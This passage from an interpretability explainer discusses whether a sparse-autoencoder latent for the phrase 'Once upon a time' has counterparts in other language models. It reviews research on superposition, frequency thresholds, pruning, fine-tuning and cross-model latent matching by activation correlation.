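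Retraining the SAE on the first model replaces the general figure of 30% with an estimate for this particular latent. If the "Once upon a time" latent reappears in nine out of ten runs, and the second model's SAE has a similar design and training text, 90% is a reasonable guess for the chance that this SAE finds the feature if the second model has it. An unsuccessful search would then lower the probability that the second model has the feature from 0.8 to 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29. If the latent reappears in only one run out of ten, the same search would lower that probability to 0.78.

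## Predicting whether another model has the same feature

The 80% in that last calculation was an assumption. A better starting estimate needs an account of why a model would form a feature for "Once upon a time" at all, and why a second model would do the same. Six conditions matter:

- **Both training sets contain the pattern often enough.** Training changes a model's weights in response to its prediction errors, and a pattern that hardly ever occurs causes too few errors to have a lasting effect.
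- **Representing the pattern improves prediction.** After "Once upon a", a model that recognises the phrase can be nearly certain of "time".
- **The second model has room for the feature.** Each additional feature overlaps with others and adds some noise to them.
- **The two tokenizers divide the pattern in similar ways.** Otherwise the models face different prediction problems on the same text.
- **The layers under comparison do similar work.** A feature can be present in one part of a model and absent from another.
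- **Later fine-tuning hasn't changed the feature.** Further training on new text moves the weights again.

If one training set lacks the phrase, the other conditions hardly matter. A mismatch between tokenizers or layers is less serious, because it may only make a shared feature harder to find.

### Frequency and importance in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the first three conditions in a network small enough to analyse completely. It squeezes a list x of n features into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to recover the original:

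h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = average of I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. If training shrinks that column to zero, the network doesn't represent the feature. The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance, which stands for how useful the feature would be to a real model.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were present less often. When all five were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

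Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. The two features that shared one number in the first section, h = f₁ − f₂, are enough to show the balance. Let f₁ have an importance of 1 and be present on a share p₁ of tokens. Let f₂ be a feature for a phrase, with importance I and a much smaller share p₂. If the two occur independently, the expected losses are roughly:

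loss from leaving out the phrase = I × p₂

loss from sharing the number = p₁ × p₂ × (1 + I)

The second line is the loss from cases in which both features are present. With p₁ = 1%, p₂ = 0.013% (the density of latent 2150) and I = 1, leaving out the phrase adds a loss of 0.00013, while sharing adds 0.0000026, one-fiftieth as much.

Both losses are proportional to p₂, so even a very rare feature can be worth including if it is important enough. If I is below about 0.01, the noise added to f₁ outweighs the benefit. Frequency matters when there isn't room for every feature, because the net gain from including one, p₂ × (I − p₁(1 + I)), is proportional to p₂. If two phrases are equally important, one that occurs on 0.013% of tokens brings 1,300 times the gain of one that occurs on one token in ten million.

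Even if a stock phrase is rare, recognising it can greatly improve a language model's predictions where it occurs. If a model gives "time" a probability of 0.1% after an ordinary "a" and 95% after "Once upon a", recognising the phrase lowers the prediction loss on that token by ln(950), or about 6.9, which is a very large improvement for one token. A sequence like "very old house" might be just as frequent, but recognising it as a unit improves predictions little beyond what its individual words allow.

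### Wider models have room for rarer features

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network with 10,000 equally important features and varied the number of dimensions, m. In narrow networks, some features had clear directions and others had almost none, even when all were equally frequent. Above a critical width, the network represented every feature. That width grows roughly as

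m* ≈ constant × E × ln(n / E)

where E is the average number of features present at once. For 10,000 features with 50 present at a time, and a constant of 1, it is about 265.

When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more likely to have a direction, and the rarest were the last to gain one as the network grew wider. This agrees with the recovery principle for SAE dictionaries, although here the limit is the model's capacity, not the dictionary's.

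Suppose a language model had a million features, with 100 present on each token. The formula would give a critical width of about 920. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and Llama 3.1 8B's has 4,096, so GPT-2 would have to drop some of its rarest features and Llama would not. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real counts and Guo and colleagues tested only moderate differences in frequency. The direction of the effect is more useful. If two models share their training text, a narrow feature in the smaller one is likely to exist in the larger one, but the reverse is less certain.

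### How common is common enough?

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for frequency thresholds in real models. For factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, they tested whether a single linear map could take the model's internal vector for "France" to its vector for "Paris", and do the same for other countries. Their main score was the share of cases in which using this map to edit the subject's vector changed the model's answer to the intended one.

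The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. It averaged above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least 1,000 times in the training of OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training made no difference. The larger models needed fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

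These thresholds are for facts and may not carry over to phrases. If they are even roughly right for phrases, the first condition is easy to meet. OLMo's training set has roughly two trillion tokens, so a phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens appears in it about 200,000 times, or 50 times the highest threshold.

A model can also give correct answers about a relation without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included worked examples, but the linear map for that relation scored only 44%. The star and constellation pairs had appeared together just 21 times on average. A model might likewise complete a rare phrase correctly without a direction for it, so correct completions are weak evidence of a feature.

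The first condition is hard to check because many developers don't publish their training text. Merullo and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting a predictor of word frequency on OLMo-7B's linear maps and applying it to GPT-J. Its estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of the objects in the relations, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Some errors were much larger, including a 346-fold overestimate for the constellation Boötes.

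### The dictionary has a threshold of its own

A concept is much less likely to have its own latent in an SAE than to be represented in the model. The best-known evidence is from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latents in the team's three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They used 100 to 200 concepts of each kind and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

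Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that were active at least once in ten million tokens. The dictionary of 34 million latents had only about 12 million live ones, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents for the same chance.

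A dictionary with 32,768 live latents would have a threshold of about 0.003%. The five story-opening latents have densities of 0.006% to 0.013%, but these can't be compared with the threshold directly, because density measures how many tokens a latent is active on and the threshold applies to how often a concept occurs. If a latent is active on all four tokens of "Once upon a time", a density of 0.013% means that the phrase starts at 0.0033% of tokens, which is barely enough. A density of 0.006% would mean 0.0015%, which is too low for this dictionary but enough for one with 131,072 live latents, where the threshold is about 0.0008%.

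A phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens (0.00001%) is about 300 times too rare for the smaller dictionary and 76 times too rare for the larger. A dictionary would need around ten million live latents to include a feature for it, or 29 million in total if 65% were dead. The phrase could still occur 200,000 times in the model's training data, so the model may have a feature for it that a search through an ordinary public dictionary would probably miss.

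Testing the rule on the story-opening latents is circular, because their densities come from latents that SAEs have already found, and a phrase too rare to get a latent has no density. The five latents would look consistent with the rule even if it were wrong about most phrases. A fair test would start from a list of phrases, count how often each appears in ordinary text, and only then look for latents, as Templeton and colleagues did with the elements.

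They could not tell whether the model's training text or the SAE's caused the pattern, because the two were very similar. An example from image models suggests that the SAE's data can limit which features it learns. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE had no latent for purple underparts in a collection of bird photographs, and attributes this to the very small number of such birds in the data.

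A model can also have information that has no latent of its own in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, yet the model could list all of them. They point out that latents for large non-capital cities and for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City.

### Training time and model size

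Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, followed concepts through the training of Pythia-12B. They trained an SAE on the finished model's activations for exam questions, kept the latents with reliable labels, and checked which were active at 25 earlier points in training. Fewer than 3% were active in the first 1,000 steps and more than 99% at the end. But the share of active latents fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps.

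They also compared ten Pythia models of different sizes, after rotating each one's activations to align them with the largest model's. Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5% of the concepts, while the 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%.

Such a sharp threshold doesn't apply to stock phrases. GPT-2 small, with only about 124 million parameters, has a latent whose label and top promoted token both point to "Once upon a time". The SAE in the Pythia study had just 512 latents, with one active per question, and its labels were as broad as "Business and Economic Dynamics". The method can also miss a feature that a smaller model has. If the rotation doesn't align the smaller model's direction for economics with the large model's, the large model's latent stays inactive.

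A 2023 student project, *Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, found a more gradual effect of size. It compared SAEs for Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and their latents were more strongly correlated when the models were closer in size. The project also compared models trained on the same text with and without duplicate documents. In the first layer, the closest pairs of latents had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, against a baseline of 0.15. This is low for models that differ only in how often they saw repeated text, although raw cosines between separately trained models are hard to interpret. Removing duplicates also affects stock phrases more than most other text.

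### Layers and tokenizers

Sawmya and colleagues' results are more directly useful for choosing which layers to compare. Judging by how similar their activations are, Pythia-12B's 36 layers fall into three groups: the first three, the middle 32, and the last. Latents from the middle layers were active mainly near the layer their SAE was trained on. Latents from the earliest layers faded in the middle of the model and partly returned at the end.

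This makes layer numbers a poor guide. Latent 2150 comes from the start of GPT-2, while the four Llama latents come from Llama's middle and later layers. The natural place to look for a counterpart of 2150 is in Llama's first few layers. The last layer is a possible second choice, given the returning latents, but a latent there is more likely to concern the next token than the current one.

We have only reasoning, not direct evidence, to predict how a different tokenizer would affect the feature. If a tokenizer keeps "upon" whole, the model can predict it after "Once" in one step. If another splits it into "up" and "on", the model has to predict two tokens, and "up" also begins many other continuations. The second model would still benefit from recognising the phrase, but its feature might activate at a different point. If a tokenizer treated the whole phrase as one token, the model would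 have little need for a separate feature, because the token's own vector would already identify the phrase. Comparing activity on the last character of the phrase, instead of on a particular token, avoids some of these problems.

### Survival under pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller or faster. It is a mild test of whether features recur, because the pruned model has the same origin as the full one. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained SAEs on three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters before and after pruning. A latent counted as surviving if it and a latent in the other SAE were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

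Rare latents survived far more often than frequent ones. The table compares the rarest fifth of latents with the most frequent fifth after pruning removed 30% of the weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, and Wanda also accounts for how strong each weight's input usually is.

| Model and method | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude | 76.0% | 14.6% |
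| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda | 95.7% | 56.5% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent latents depend on weights with many uses, while rare ones depend on more specialised weights that pruning is less likely to remove. If so, features with narrow labels would be more likely to survive pruning.

The higher match rate between SAEs trained before and after pruning may come from a shared random seed. Only 1–4% of latents matched between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, and it would be strange for a pruned model to match the original better than the original matches itself. The paper used the SAE with seed 0 as the reference for its comparisons. If the SAE for the pruned model also started from seed 0, the two dictionaries began with identical directions, and rare latents may have stayed near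 their starting points in both because they get few training updates. The paper treats the gap between the two match rates as a sign of real structure, but comparing seed 0 before pruning with seed 1 afterwards would settle the question.

The study's test of effects doesn't help much. Removing latents that survived changed the output about as much as removing latents that didn't, with differences of at most 1.2%. But the test used only 64 prompts of 256 tokens, or 16,384 tokens in total. A latent as rare as latent 2150 would be active on about two of them, so removing it would usually do nothing. The measured change may come mostly from replacing the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

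Reusing the same SAE on both models avoids the problem of seeds. Borobia and colleagues ran Google's existing SAE for Gemma 3 on a copy of the model after pruning half its weights with Wanda. The share of variance the SAE did not explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Anyone with labels for the original model could keep using the same SAE after checking that the latents they care about still activate on the right texts.

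### Transfer to fine-tuned models

The same approach works for fine-tuning, where someone trains an existing model further on a narrower set of texts. A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, applied SAEs for two base models to fine-tuned versions of those models. For Mistral-7B and a version trained on mathematics problems, the two models' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and the SAE still worked reasonably well. For Gemma-2b and a version trained on Python code, the similarity was only 0.67, and the SAE did much worse on almost every measure.

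The contrast isn't entirely fair, because Gemma's Python version was fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned model, which put it two rounds of fine-tuning away from the base model. Some individual latents also seemed to transfer even though the SAE as a whole did badly. Kissane and colleagues, in earlier work that the project summarises, found that a little more training restored the SAE's performance in such cases.

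Mathematics problems and Python code contain few fairy tales, so fine-tuning on either would put little pressure on a model to remove or preserve a story-opening feature. Measuring the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations takes little compute and should come before any search for individual latents.

### Do models converge in general?

Some researchers expect models to become alike for deeper reasons than shared training text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different data, training objectives and even types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. It gives two arguments that apply to language models. The first is that fewer internal representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so broad training leaves fewer representations a model could learn. The second is that a larger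 model is more likely to be able to express the best solution, so large models should tend to find the same one.

Their main evidence comes from comparing models' nearest neighbours on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they took the ten images that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The overlap was larger for better language models.

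Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more data. With 1,024 pairs, the overlap for one vision model and one language model was 0.135, or between one and two items out of ten. With 15 million pairs, it fell to 0.008. Among so many candidates, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed level only when the lists grew with the collection, so that each held 1% of all items. They concluded that images and text share broad categories but not finer structure. They also found that recent language models with better scores on reasoning benchmarks are no longer more similar to vision models.

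Two other papers disagree about what remains. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the similarity scores for model width and for searching through many layers. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement between neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to both critiques in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the correction for layers can remove a real trend, so overall convergence is an open question. They also showed that an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter and explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues reported.

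Most of this dispute is about images and text, and the evidence of similarity between language models is much stronger. In Koepke and colleagues' large collections, pairs of models with the same type of input still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. They also compared how six language models ordered captions by similarity within a single image category, and found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

Even so, these numbers describe whole captions, so they are weak evidence about a feature for a four-word phrase. The Platonic argument also fits this kind of feature poorly, because nothing in the physical world makes stories begin with "Once upon a time", and a model can only learn it from people's writing. The argument from many tasks still applies if the models' training text is shared, because every model that predicts English web text has to deal with the same phrase.

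### Predictions for "Once upon a time"

The probabilities below are judgements based on the six conditions, and nobody has measured them. Each is the probability that the model itself has the feature, not that a particular SAE has a latent for it.

| Second model | Feature for the exact English phrase | Feature for story openings in general |
|---|---|---|
| Larger English model | 95% | 90% |
| Spanish model trained on almost no English | 10% | 85% |
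| Spanish model trained on a lot of English as well | 80% | 90% |
| Model trained only on code | 30% | 15% |
| English model fine-tuned on code | 85% | 80% |

The larger English model meets every condition as long as its tokenizer is ordinary and the search covers the right layers. Llama 3.1 8B is a partial confirmation, since it has four latents with story-opening labels but only one of them promotes the word "upon".

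A feature for "Érase una vez" and "Había una vez", the usual openings of Spanish fairy tales, would be much more useful in a Spanish model than one for "Once upon a time". The Spanish feature could be very similar to the English one, but the label "Once upon a time" would be false for it. If the training text also included plenty of English, the model may have features for the separate phrases and a broader one that covers both languages. The broader feature is plausible because Templeton and colleagues found many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages.

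Models trained on code are the hardest to judge. The phrase appears in comments, sample data and test strings, perhaps often enough for a large model to learn it. But "Once" has other common uses in code (in Go, it names a type that runs a function a single time), and there are few stories to predict. Templeton and colleagues found that latents for Python syntax carried over partly to Java but not to Haskell, so features for code can be quite specific to one kind of text. A model that learned English before code is much more likely to have the feature, although the result for Gemma-2b shows that further training may have changed its activations a lot.

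These differences affect how to interpret a failed search. Suppose an SAE has a 90% chance of capturing the feature if the model has it, and a search for the exact phrase finds nothing. The probability that the larger English model has the feature falls from 95% to about 66%, so it is worth trying another layer or a wider dictionary. For the model trained only on code, the probability falls from 30% to about 4%, so there is little reason to keep looking.

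## Matching latents by their activity on the same text

To find a latent's match in a second model's dictionary, we can run both models on the same text and compare where their latents are active. If a latent in one model is active on the same words as a latent in the other, the two probably respond to the same thing. We can't match them by decoder direction, because separately trained models have their own coordinates.

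To look for a counterpart to GPT-2's latent 2150 in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher would:

1. run both models and their SAEs on the same text;
2. line up the two sets of tokens;
3. record every latent's activation at every shared position, including the zeros;
4. compute the Pearson correlation between latent 2150 and each Llama latent, and keep the highest;
5. take that Llama latent and find its own best partner in GPT-2's dictionary;
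6. repeat the search with the texts deliberately mismatched, to see how high a correlation chance produces.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) matched SAEs across four language models and kept the zero activations, because a token on which only one of two latents is active is a real disagreement between them.

### Lining up the tokens

The GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 tokenizers both split "Once upon a time" into four tokens, so the phrase itself doesn't cause misalignment. But they often split names, numbers and rare words differently, and a single difference in token count shifts the position of every later token.

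Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, aligned the two models' tokens by comparing the text they spell. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the algorithm extends the shorter piece until both read "1989". It then keeps each model's activation on the last token of the piece. On 1,000 texts, it fully aligned 99.2% for one pair of models and 99.1% for another. Most failures were chat transcripts, often with curly quotation marks or emoji. After a failure, the algorithm drops the rest of the text, so it would usually keep a phrase near the start of a story.

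Ognev and colleagues extended the method to several models at once and ignored differences in capitalization and spacing when comparing the text. With four tokenizers and four million aligned positions, 93% of the pieces of text were a single token in every model.

Another option is to use the first token of each word instead of the last, as *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) does when it matches a model's tokens to dictionary-style words. For phrases, the last token is safer. If a phrase ended in "time" and a tokenizer split that word into two pieces, the activation on the first piece would come before the phrase was complete.

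The "Once" that opens a story is often the first word of the document. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that activation vectors in a Qwen model could be ten times their usual length, especially on the first token, and they left such outliers out of training. The same filter would remove many of the tokens that matter here. Putting a title or an unrelated sentence before the story avoids this.

Even a one-token offset can hide a real match. Suppose a latent in one model is active on "time" in 100 occurrences of the same phrase, and its counterpart in the other model is active on the comma that follows. Both are active in every occurrence but never on the same token, so their correlation is about zero. The same offset would barely affect a broad latent that stays active for 50 consecutive tokens, since 49 of the 50 would still overlap.

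The correlations are therefore worth recomputing with one record shifted by a token or two in each direction. Comparing the highest activation in each sentence also works but is less precise, because a latent for "Once upon a time" may match one for "princess" that is active later in the same sentence.

### What the correlation means

Suppose one latent is active on 400 tokens in a million, another is active on 200, and they are active together on 180. If activity counts only as on or off, then with N tokens in total the Pearson correlation is

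r = (N × both − a × b) / √(a(N − a) × b(N − b))

where a and b are the numbers of tokens on which each latent is active. This gives 179,920,000 / 282,758,000, or about 0.64. When both latents are rare, the formula is almost the same as

r ≈ both / √(a × b) = 180 / √80,000 ≈ 0.64

The same number comes from multiplying two shares and taking the square root. The 180 shared tokens are 45% of the first latent's activity and 90% of the second's, and √(0.45 × 0.90) is 0.64. The correlation alone doesn't reveal this imbalance, as a few other cases show:

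| Latent in model A | Latent in model B | Active together | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 200 tokens | 180 | 0.64 |
| 250 tokens | 250 tokens | 160 | 0.64 |
| All four tokens of the phrase, 100 times | Only "time", the same 100 times | 100 | 0.50 |
| "time", 100 times | The next comma, the same 100 times | 0 | 0.00 |

In the first row, model B's latent is nearly a special case of model A's, so a label for B's latent would be too narrow for A's. In the second row, each latent has much activity that the other lacks. The label "Once upon a time" fits both latents in the third row perfectly, yet their correlation is lower than in the first two rows. Anyone reusing a label should therefore look at the two shares as well as the correlation.

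Correlations computed from activation values also depend on how strong the activations are, and for a narrow latent a single token can determine the result. Suppose two latents are each active on ten tokens, only one of which they share. Both have an activation of 50 on the shared token and 2 on their other nine. Their correlation is 2,500 / 2,536, or about 0.99. If activity were recorded only as on or off, it would be 0.10. A large gap between the two correlations is a reason to read the examples.

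### How much text a narrow latent needs

In a million tokens, a latent with a density of 0.006% is active about 60 times. If it is active on all four tokens of "Once upon a time", those 60 activations come from only 15 occurrences of the phrase. If a candidate partner is active in 12 of the 15, the true share of occurrences where it is active could be between about 52% and 96%.

With much less text, chance matches become common. In 30,000 tokens, such a latent would be active about twice. Suppose the other dictionary has 32,768 latents, each active on two random tokens. About four of them would share one active token with the first latent, and each would have a correlation of 0.5 with it. In a million tokens, two latents that were each active on 60 tokens and shared one would have a correlation of only 0.017.

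Small samples can also make shared latents look exclusive to one model. Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary for four models. Using 20,000 tokens, they found 1,397 latents that only one model seemed to use regularly. With 100,000 tokens, 305 of these still seemed exclusive to one model, 497 turned out to be shared, and 593 fell below the threshold for regular use.

Searching a large text collection for a known phrase and running the models only on the passages found takes less compute than running them on the whole collection. If the phrase occurs 15 times per million tokens, finding 500 occurrences means searching about 33 million tokens, but with 128-token passages the models process only 64,000.

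A targeted sample has a serious bias, though, because it can inflate the correlation between a general latent and a more specific one. Suppose a million ordinary tokens include "time" 1,000 times, 15 of them in "Once upon a time". If one latent is active on every "time" and another only on "time" in that phrase, their correlation would be 15 / √(1,000 × 15), or 0.12. In 500 passages chosen because they contain the phrase, "time" might appear only 50 times outside it. The correlation between the same two latents would then be 500 / √(550 × 500), or 0.95.

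To avoid this, the sample should also include plenty of text with "once", "upon" and "time" in other contexts. An even better method is to use the targeted passages to measure how often the partner is active when the phrase appears, and ordinary text to measure how much of the partner's activity falls on the phrase. In the example these are 100% and 1.5%, and the low second figure shows that the match is false.

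### Choosing the pairs

Suppose GPT-2's dictionary has one latent for "Once upon a time" and another for "Once" at the start of any sentence. Llama's dictionary has only a general latent for "Once", and one for princesses. The correlations are:

| | Llama: "Once" | Llama: princesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: "Once upon a time" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2: "Once" at the start of a sentence | 0.80 | 0.01 |

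Many-to-one matching gives each GPT-2 latent its best partner, even if another latent already has it. Both GPT-2 latents would match Llama's "Once".

Mutual-best matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best partner. The "Once" latents would stay paired, and the phrase latent would have no match.

One-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm would also put the two "Once" latents together, but the phrase latent would have to take the princesses.

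One-to-one matching is useful for scoring whole dictionaries, but a forced pair like this one is useless for labelling. To place a single label, it makes sense to search many-to-one and then check the match in the other direction. If the match isn't mutual, the partner may be broader, as it is here, or the second dictionary may have split the feature. If two latents each cover a different half of a feature, each has a correlation of only 0.71 with a latent that covers all of it. Adding their activations before computing the correlation raises it to 1.

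Requiring mutual matches also raises the median correlation. Ognev and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds, and found a median of 0.77 for best partners and 0.87 for mutual-best pairs. The second figure is higher partly because it excludes latents with no clear partner.

### What chance produces

The highest of 32,768 correlations will be above zero even if none of the latents is related to the one being matched. A fair baseline therefore also has to select the highest correlation. One way to compute it is to pair the first model's activations on each document with the second model's activations on a different document, then repeat the search. Moving whole documents preserves the bursts in which latents tend to be active, which shuffling individual tokens would destroy.

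When Ognev and colleagues paired latents at random with others of similar frequency, the typical correlation was about zero. When they searched for the best match between single coordinates of two models' residual streams, which aren't expected to correspond, the median correlation was 0.14. A best-partner correlation of 0.15 would be well above the first baseline but barely above the second.

### Results before 2025

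Bricken and colleagues' 2023 median correlation of 0.72 came from two one-layer transformers with the same design and training text, which are close to the best possible conditions for matching. The Arabic-script latent's activity had a correlation of 0.91 with its partner's, but their scores for output tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. As with the "pone" latent, this disagreement came mostly from small effects on irrelevant tokens.

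To measure effects that matter, they multiplied each latent's activation on a token by the score it gives to the token that actually comes next:

attribution = activation on this token × score for the next token

If a latent has an activation of 3 on "Once" and gives " upon" a score of 0.5, its attribution there is 1.5. Irrelevant tokens have little effect on the comparison because they rarely come next. In these models, latents with similar activations generally had similar attributions too, so latents matched by activity usually had similar effects. In deeper models, later layers can change a latent's effect, so matching by activity is a less reliable way to find latents with similar effects.

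Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matches between individual neurons instead of SAE latents. They ran five versions of GPT-2, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models and subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated copy of a layer. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no threshold is principled.

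Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium counted as universal, compared with 1.26% of neurons in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons were active less often than others in their layers and usually had clear meanings, such as a particular letter or a comma on the previous token. This is mild evidence that rarely active units are not mostly specific to one model. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

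*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and carries a running state from token to token. The two models share a tokenizer and training text. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of each model, ran both models on a million tokens, and searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia latent.

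| Pythia latents matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with SAEs trained from another seed | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with changing the model's seed. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba.

However, the best matches were mostly latents for single tokens. SAEs find many such latents even in networks with random weights, so some of this agreement may reflect the shared text more than anything the models learned. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the complexity of latents from 1 to 5, with single tokens at 1 and phrases at 3. Complex latents had lower correlations, typically between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents with the same theme may respond most strongly to different examples. Most latents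 with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. A correlation of 0.6 could therefore be a good match for a latent that responds to a phrase like "Once upon a time", although a latent for one fixed string may behave more like a single-token latent.

They also found that partners tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had a partner near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Mamba's circuits often store information about a token at the next position. That result doesn't concern the matched latents, but it is a reason to try shifting activations by one token when comparing models with different designs.

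### Newer models from different developers

In a harder and more realistic test, Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs on one late layer each of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, then searched for each latent's best partner using 100,000 tokens. The median correlation was 0.45, and it ranged from 0.40 to 0.51 across the six pairs of models. A typical matched latent and its partner shared about 15 of their 50 strongest tokens.

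Several differences could explain why this is so much lower than the 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba. The newer models have different tokenizers and training text. The search covered one layer of each model instead of all layers, and late layers contain more complex latents, which also had lower correlations in the earlier study. The type of SAE may also matter, since Ognev and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which vary more between seeds than the L1 SAEs Wang and colleagues used.

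SAE training can't account for the whole gap, because two SAEs on the same Qwen3 model reached 0.77, though that comparison used only one pair of seeds on one model. The result suggests using a latent's correlation with its own counterpart after retraining as a baseline. If latent 2150 in GPT-2's SAE typically reaches 0.6 after retraining, a correlation of 0.55 with a Llama latent is close to the best that matching could achieve.

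### Whole feature spaces and groups of concepts

To compare the geometry of two dictionaries, Lan and colleagues first paired their latents by correlation. They then removed pairs whose most strongly activating tokens were mostly punctuation or padding, pairs with no strongly activating token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This usually left 10–30% of the pairs.

They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs with two measures that are unaffected by rotation. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions and measures how strongly the best-matching combinations of those dimensions correlate. RSA tests whether latents that are far apart in one dictionary have partners that are far apart in the other.

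For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. The overall arrangement of the latents was therefore quite similar, but the distances between individual latents were much less similar. Late layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B had an SVCCA score of 0.3, with only 7% of pairs left after filtering.

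They also compared groups of latents whose strongest tokens belonged to one concept. These are the SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each family, with the average for randomly shuffled pairs in brackets:

| Concept group | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
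| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

All of these beat chance at the usual 5% level except countries in Gemma, a group of only 21 latents.

These scores are weak evidence about any one label. A group of latents can have a similar arrangement in two models even if some of its pairs are wrong. Good pairs can also come from dictionaries with different geometry. In some layers, for example, the average activation correlation was about 0.6 but SVCCA was 0.03. Because of the filters, the results cover only the minority of latents that already matched well.

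The samples were too small for narrow latents, as this comparison shows:

| Study | Tokens used for matching | Expected active tokens at a density of 0.006% |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, Llama | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| Lan and colleagues, Pythia | 30,000 | 1.8 |
| Ognev and colleagues | 100,000 | 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million | 60 |
| Gurnee and colleagues (neurons) | 100 million | 6,000 |

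Ognev and colleagues required at least ten active tokens from both latents in a pair, which would usually exclude a latent with a density of 0.006%. None of the SAE studies here shows how well latents as narrow as the story-opening ones match across models. Only Wang and colleagues used enough text to learn much about such latents, but they didn't report results by density.

### Story openings in other languages

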